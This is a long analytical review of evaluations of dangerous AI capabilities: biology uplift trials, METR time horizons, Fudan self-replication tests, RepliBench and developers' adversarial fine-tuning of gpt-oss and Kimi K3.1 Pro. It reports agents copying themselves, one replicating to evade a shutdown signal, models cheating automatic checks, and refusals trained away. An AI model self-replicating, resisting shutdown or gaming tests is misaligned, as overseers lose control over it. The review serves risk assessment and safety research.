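OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They then wrote answers to tasks covering the whole process of creating a biological threat. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version without guardrails, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024).

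On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Each of the four groups had about 25 people. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least around 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

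*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team exercise at RAND in which participants played the attackers. Fifteen small teams had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed AI models. Experts rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. AI CERTs reports that teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

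If that p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided t-test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the study would not have detected a gain of half a point. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, RAND acknowledged that the results also depended heavily on who was in each team. A team with jailbreaking experience scored highest, but one team is not enough to separate the effect of that skill from everything else its members knew. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should not treat either study as conclusive.

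In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that earlier assessments had exaggerated how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. They put questions to three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three could accurately guide someone through making a known virus.

Brent and McKelvey tested newer models than those in the 2024 exercise, but the two studies also measured different things. Mouton and colleagues compared teams that had AI with teams that had only the internet. Brent and McKelvey checked whether a model could describe the necessary steps correctly, without a comparison group or anyone following the instructions. A model can pass that test and still add little to what a determined person would find online.

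### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 153 people that CSIS cites. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone in both groups had four hours of training in using AI before the trial.

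Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They received objectives but no protocols, chose their own materials from an inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing virus particles. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three. The table gives the results for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group, and some percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences in the paper.

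| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

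Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But several intervals are very wide. For the core tasks, the data are consistent with a large fall in the success rate, a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, or anything in between.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a benefit as large as they had planned for, but it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

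There were some signs that AI helped modestly. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment.

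After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, though the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

The models were least useful for cloning, where they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as people without it to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

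Two smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten novices, five of them with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) says the pilot's results leaned in favour of AI. It also lists an eight-person Anthropic trial that found no evidence of uplift. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 10% of the time.

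### Much larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who worked only on computers. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, did longer design and programming tasks, each either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

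Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the low end of that interval would mean a rise from 5% to about 12%, so the study clearly found a benefit.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
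| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Getting a sequence past DNA screening | 0% | 0% |

With AI, the novices outscored experts on both question sets in the table. The exception was the long virology task, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and didn't have to find it. Only about 15 people did that task, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

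The results for the question sets depend on ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good with AI, since the participants included people who had tested language models. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of common laboratory techniques, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. People sometimes distrusted correct answers or chose the wrong answer when models disagreed. About 80% of the participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, so part of the improvement came from passing on the model's answers.

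The closed models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

### Why the results diverge

Both studies relied on models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain much of the difference. Part of the difference comes from how the studies report their results. The laboratory trial's 1.25 for cell culture is a ratio of success rates, while the computer study's 4.16 is an odds ratio. Expressed as an odds ratio, the 1.25 would be about 1.8, which is still much lower than 4.16.

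A written test requires only correct answers, but laboratory work also requires practical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and noticing when a culture looks unhealthy. A video may teach these skills better than text. Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory, where one wrong choice of material can ruin days of work. The large benefit that AISI found for non-experts fits this explanation, because the non-experts only had to write laboratory instructions, not follow them.

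The hardest step also limits how many people can finish a long procedure. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at cloning, so at most 12 (16%) could have completed all three core tasks, even if AI had guaranteed success at cell culture and virus production. A model that helps a lot with most of a procedure may therefore have almost no effect on how many people finish it. A newer model that fixed the cloning errors could have a large effect, even if it was only slightly better at everything else.

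### What the trials could not control

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. One concern was participants' skill with AI. An interviewee thought that someone new to AI might get little out of it but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. In the laboratory trial, some people barely used the models and others used up to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so if skill made a difference, it was probably in how people used AI rather than how much.

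Models can also change during a trial. GPT-5 became available to participants about six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, so the result reflects a mixture of models, most of them older. A developer may alter a closed model without announcing it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed the same model refusing more often than before. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing an open-weight model, since a downloaded copy stays the same.

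Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also hard. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Rare outcomes are a more serious difficulty. Trials measure average effects on volunteers, while decisions about safety often depend on what a few determined people might do. Suppose AI raised the chance of completing a dangerous project fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. A trial with 77 people in each group would still have about a 63% chance of producing no successes in either group. Each trial can also test only one route to a result, and a model that doesn't help with that route may help with another.

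Researchers disagree about what to do when a trial is too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), recommends stating clearly which effects a trial could not have detected. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift trials should drop formal hypothesis tests and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That detail is useful, as the cloning errors show, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to know roughly how large a danger the trial could have missed.

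### Do scores overstate the help, or do trials understate it?

Hong and colleagues conclude that strong test scores may exaggerate how much models help in a real laboratory. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter. If so, an open-weight model that outscores virologists on VCT could still be a poor guide for someone who has never grown cells. The two 2026 studies support this fairly well, since much the same models produced large gains on written questions but no clear gain in finished laboratory work.

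Alternatively, the trials may have recruited the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions, recognise bad answers and handle the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more than the students, although neither gain was conclusive.

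The laboratory trial found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more from AI, but it could hardly test this because its participants were chosen for their inexperience, and 84% scored in the bottom third of the experience scale. All three laboratory trials recruited novices, so they provide almost no evidence about how much a trained biologist would gain from the same models.

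## How long can these models work without human help, and can they copy themselves?

In mid-2025, the best open-weight model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. Open-weight models from 2024 could already start a working copy of themselves on a computer that researchers had prepared, which is far easier than spreading across the internet while someone tries to stop them. Much less public evidence exists on either ability than on hacking, and most of it is older.

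Autonomy tests measure whether a model can finish long tasks alone, do AI research, acquire resources such as money and computing power, and copy itself to another machine. A long attack on a network requires the first ability. A model with all four might keep running and improving after its owner had lost control of it.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The model then attempts the same tasks several times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. If t is that time and h is the model's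 time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 minutes to 10 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 31 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon is 3.8 minutes. Those two points imply a β (the steepness of the success curve) of about 0.45, and therefore a 29% chance of success on a task that takes a person two hours.

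A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can be left running. When models complete a task, they usually do so faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have helped it with only some of the tasks it failed.

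### DeepSeek and Qwen beside closed models

In June 2025, METR published estimates of the time horizons of six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The table pairs five of them with closed models released at about the same time. Horizons are in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Open-weight model | Horizon | Closed model | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 2 (1 to 5) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 (9 to 35) |
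| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5 (2 to 11) | o1-preview (September 2024) | 22 (11 to 40) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18 (9 to 35) | o1 (December 2024) | 39 (18 to 82) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 (14 to 51) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 54 (28 to 89) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 (13 to 64) | o3 (April 2025) | 92 (46 to 169) |

METR concluded that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as autonomous as frontier models from late 2024. The intervals for R1-0528 and o3 overlap, but we can be more confident that o3 was ahead than this overlap suggests, because both models attempted largely the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks would tend to affect both. o3's lead was larger when METR required more reliability. Its time horizon at 80% reliability was 20 minutes, more than five times R1-0528's.

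METR may have underestimated the open-weight models. It spent about one workday per model trying to draw out its best performance, less than it spent on some earlier models, and it ran the models through outside hosts. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that some hosts may run a model in a degraded form, which would make open models seem further behind than they are. Cheating had little effect on the estimates. METR confirmed 15 cheating attempts in R1-0528's 1,048 runs on the longer tasks. In most of them, the model tried to pass the automatic checks without doing the work. METR gave no credit for runs that its monitor flagged.

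In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, then get harder at a fairly steady rate. Most of the open-weight models in the table have horizons within that 2 to 30 minute range. Qwen2.5-72B and R1-0528 may therefore be closer in ability than the sixfold difference in their horizons suggests, while o3's threefold lead over R1-0528 may represent a larger difference in ability.

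Uncertainty about the human times affects the absolute figures more than these comparisons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move open and closed models in the same direction.

### The gap in measurements after 2025

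METR later tested gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). As of May 2026, METR's time-horizon page listed no newer open-weight models, so it had no estimate for the generation that includes GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Closed models improved quickly in the meantime. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. That estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR now considers any estimate above 16 hours from that set of tasks unreliable.

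In November 2026 METR published results from a set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

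The time horizons of 2026's open-weight models are almost certainly well over half an hour too. Kimi K3 once completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, but one task isn't enough to estimate a time horizon.

### Can they do AI research?

A model that could do AI research alone might speed up the development of its own successors. METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models included RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, but METR combined the results with those from other software tasks into a single time horizon. The models tested are also now well behind the frontier.

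The more recent ReproBAIT biology test is also relevant because it measures how well models can rebuild biological AI tools from papers, which is largely machine-learning engineering. Kimi K3 roughly matched the closed GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding ProteinMPNN, but Kimi K3 had a published paper to follow and didn't have to decide what was worth building.

Closed frontier models still struggle with that kind of decision. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that any model, open or closed, could run a research programme.

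Measuring how much AI speeds up real research requires access to a company as well as to its model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Newsroom America reports a possible doubling in the pace of progress. Outsiders can't tell from downloading Moonshot's or Z.ai's models how much AI is speeding up work at those companies.

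### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, could copy themselves. In the tests, each model worked as an agent with access to a command line.

The agent started in a folder that held its own program files and the model's weights. It ran on an isolated machine with eight powerful graphics processors, enough to run two copies at once. The researchers told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", then left it alone. To succeed, it had to start a second model server and a second agent program that worked independently of the first. This sometimes took more than 30 steps.

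Qwen copied itself in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10. Chance could explain the difference between them, but it doesn't explain either model's successes. Neither model ever refused. In three trials Llama didn't work out what a copy needed, and in some it started a dummy server and treated it as if it were running the new copy's model. One agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault, which ended the trial.

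The experiment shows that these models could carry out the technical steps of copying, but not that they could escape anyone's control, because the researchers had supplied the goal, the files, the spare hardware and permission to use them. METR gave Qwen2.5-72B a horizon of about five minutes. If such a weak agent can copy itself nine times out of ten, copying is probably closer to routine system administration than to a long project, despite the number of steps.

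Pan and colleagues at Fudan contrast their result with tests in which OpenAI and Google found little ability to self-replicate in o1 and Gemini. The contrast doesn't show that Llama and Qwen were better at it, because the Fudan team changed the agent's software to encourage more planning. The team chose open-weight models because it could run them locally, whereas a copied agent that relied on o1 would still need OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI cut it off.

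In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent copied itself from one machine to another over a local network. The researchers had equipped both machines to run it, so the only extra step was a simple file transfer.

They also tested whether an agent could avoid being shut down. They added code that detected a shutdown signal and told the agent to copy itself first, and it did so in at least one trial. But the agent needed a warning and time to act on it. The paper calls the signal SIGKILL, which Linux programs can't intercept, so the test presumably used a gentler signal that asks a program to stop. An administrator could stop the agent by killing it without warning or turning off the machine.

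A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves and that more capable models tended to do better. This makes the original result more convincing, though the task is no more like an escape than before.

### What spreading across the internet would take

AISI's RepliBench tests more of the steps an agent would need to take to spread on its own. Its 20 evaluations measure how well a model can obtain weights, money and computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them. In some tasks the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

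AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. A model that averages 60% can therefore still fail nearly every complete attempt because of one stage. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in order without anyone noticing.

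One of these stages, obtaining the model's weights, takes almost no effort for an open-weight model because it can download them. A closed model would have to steal its weights from its developer. AISI also reports no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That is less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone who wants one to spread can tell it to.

Size is a bigger obstacle to self-copying for the strongest open-weight models than it was for those in the Fudan experiments. At two bytes per weight, Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes. Qwen3.8-2.4T, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion weights, would take up about 4,800 gigabytes. Compression can reduce both figures, but every copy of the larger model would still need a cluster of expensive processors. Clusters like this are harder to obtain, and their owners are more likely to notice the copy running.

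### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Other researchers in Shanghai reached a less alarming conclusion than the Fudan team. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers open-weight and closed models and sorts their risks into three zones. Green means that a developer can release a model with routine monitoring, yellow means that it needs stronger protections, and red means that development or release should stop. The report put no model in the red zone. Every model was green for uncontrolled AI research, and most were green for self-replication, though some reasoning models were yellow.

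Seven months earlier, the Fudan team had declared that weaker models had crossed a red line, but the two groups evidently define the line differently. The Fudan team counts a model as crossing it if the model produces a working copy of itself without help. Shanghai AI Laboratory reserves red for a risk serious enough to halt a release, so a model can copy itself in a test without being rated red. A colour rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test and threshold behind it.

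### Where the evidence is thinnest

The government evaluations that scored Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 on hacking didn't test self-replication. AISI's RepliBench results include open-weight models but don't name them, so readers can't tell how any particular one scored at obtaining money, buying computing power or keeping access to a machine.

The largest gap is survival against resistance. The Fudan agents never faced an administrator who searched for copies and deleted them, or a cloud company that closed their accounts. To keep running under those conditions, an open-weight model would need to stay hidden and pay its bills for weeks. A successful copy on a prepared machine is hardly any evidence that it could do so.

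## What did developers find when they tested their own open-weight models?

OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b, even after being retrained as an attacker might retrain it, was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and that it added little to the open-weight models people could already download. In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported that removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had made the model somewhat worse at hacking, though still far better than its predecessor.

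A developer's own tests can change its decision to release a model. Outsiders occasionally test early too, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before its weights were public. But only the developer can retrain an unpublished model, compare it with versions nobody else will see, and decide not to release it. The developer also has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

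Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated how dangerous their models were partly by measuring how often they refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw a basic flaw in this method because an attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing, so they did the adversarial fine-tuning themselves.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It used the same training methods it uses for its own reasoning models, so few real attackers could have done better at the time.

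The team made three altered versions of gpt-oss-120b. They trained the first only to stop refusing requests, after which it refused almost no unsafe ones and was otherwise about as capable as before. They trained the second further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material. They trained the third on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

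### Biology

OpenAI compared the biology version with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with the competing open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
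| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments) | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

On SecureBio's four outside tests, the retrained model's average was about the same as o3's.

The training made the biggest difference on Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model still scored below a strong expert's 54%, even though the team had created training material specifically for that skill.

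Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model's lack of refusals and its access to a browser. These are the cheapest parts of the experiment for an attacker to copy, so someone without millions of dollars might get much of the same benefit.

TroubleshootingBench is the best evidence that gpt-oss added something new. Its questions come from 52 protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, so a model can't recall the answers from training. Both the released model and the retrained one did significantly better than the open-weight rivals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that releasing gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public. But on most of the tests, at least one rival already scored about as well as the released model did without its browser.

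The comparison was also uneven, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not the other models. The others might have scored as high after the same retraining. If so, gpt-oss added less danger than it appears to have, and the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

OpenAI had already tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Its closed o4-mini did not get the same cut, but after the team trained away both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect. This is consistent with AISI's finding that filtering can work well, because AISI and its partners tried to remove the harmful material altogether.

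### Hacking

The cyber training did little to improve gpt-oss. Its score on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks seemed to rise slightly, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four of which it classed as easy, and every model, including o3, failed all of them unless it got hints.

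The original model never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, since the retrained model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or dropping a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work, so training it on a few hundred more puzzles added little.

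Wallace and colleagues then estimated how far an attacker could get by retrying. They fitted the curve

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how alike the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. By this rough estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could afford that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would be likely to attract attention.

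### How reassuring is "below o3"?

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both biology and hacking, so a model weaker than o3 was below that level too. The margin was wide in hacking but much narrower in biology, where OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only the month before.

The team may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their tools were simple. They also didn't try training the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out. An attacker who did might improve the model more than further practice alone would.

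The study is still unusually informative because it measured what a capable attacker might turn the model into, and because OpenAI published the one result that counted somewhat against release.

### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking before publishing it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training. It got better at finding and exploiting flaws as that training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

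It then ran two versions of the model, one trained with the security data and one without, on an unpublished test called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026) describes the test conditions in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a Russian news report. The tasks use real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must build an attack that runs code of its choice and retrieves a secret string. It has three attempts and no tight limit on time or tokens.

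| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash are also Moonshot's own, as Constantin reports.

This is a rare comparison between two versions of a model that differ only in their data, so it can show what the security material contributed. Comparing Kimi with DeepSeek would mix the effect of the data with hundreds of other differences. The security material contributed fairly little. K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3 with it, and gained 48 without it. General programming skill, practice at long tasks and whatever K3 already knew seem to account for most of the improvement.

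The scoring rule understates the effect, because a model can fail twice on a task and still get full credit. If the attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%.

But the effect may not be real. The four scores exactly match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21, though the total could also be a multiple of 21. If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, and chance could easily cause a difference that small. The large improvement over Kimi K3 would still be convincing.

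### What outsiders can't check

Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone can test the released version, as AISI did on its cyber ranges. Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat Moonshot's comparison, because the test is private and the company released only the version trained without the security data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them.

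The reduction also might not last. Antipov points out that other developers can train the model further on specialist data, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. OpenAI's study was designed to answer that kind of question. Moonshot could answer it by retraining K3.1 Pro on security tasks and checking whether it returns to 90.5% and how much the retraining costs.

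### What other developers published

Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard programming tests. But CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to being hijacked while working as an agent. Z.ai may have tested these privately, but people deciding whether to use the model had to wait for results from outsiders.

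Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, describes a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't change what the weights can do once they are public. The framework also calls for developers to test open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning, as OpenAI did.

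Meta's Code World Model came last of four open-weight models on every biology test that Meta published. This is good evidence that the model, at least as released, added little in that field.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information from DeepSeek about biology testing. The V4.1-Flash hacking score given above comes from a competitor.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

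OpenAI and Moonshot both argued that releasing their models carried low marginal risk because the models added little to what was already available. Withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally good one.

The answer depends on what counts as "already available". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. OpenAI gave particular weight to the difference from existing technology, including other open-weight models. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a frontier that includes closed models. It argued for K3.1 Pro on the grounds that the model trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months.

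Moonshot's version of the rule is much more permissive, because it would let a developer publish a model far ahead of every other open-weight model as long as some closed model was even better. Closed models have system-level safeguards, so an open-weight model with the same skill gives an attacker something new.

On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro would also pass the stricter version of the rule, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher. AISI's results suggest it would fail, because it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. A developer that chooses both the baseline and the test can more easily get the result it wants.

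### Many small steps

A rule that limits only the increase from each release doesn't limit the total increase. Suppose a test can't reliably distinguish two models whose scores are less than 5 points apart, and each new open-weight model scores 4 points higher than the last. Every developer can honestly report no measurable increase. After six releases, open-weight models have gained 24 points and may have passed any limit someone set at the start.

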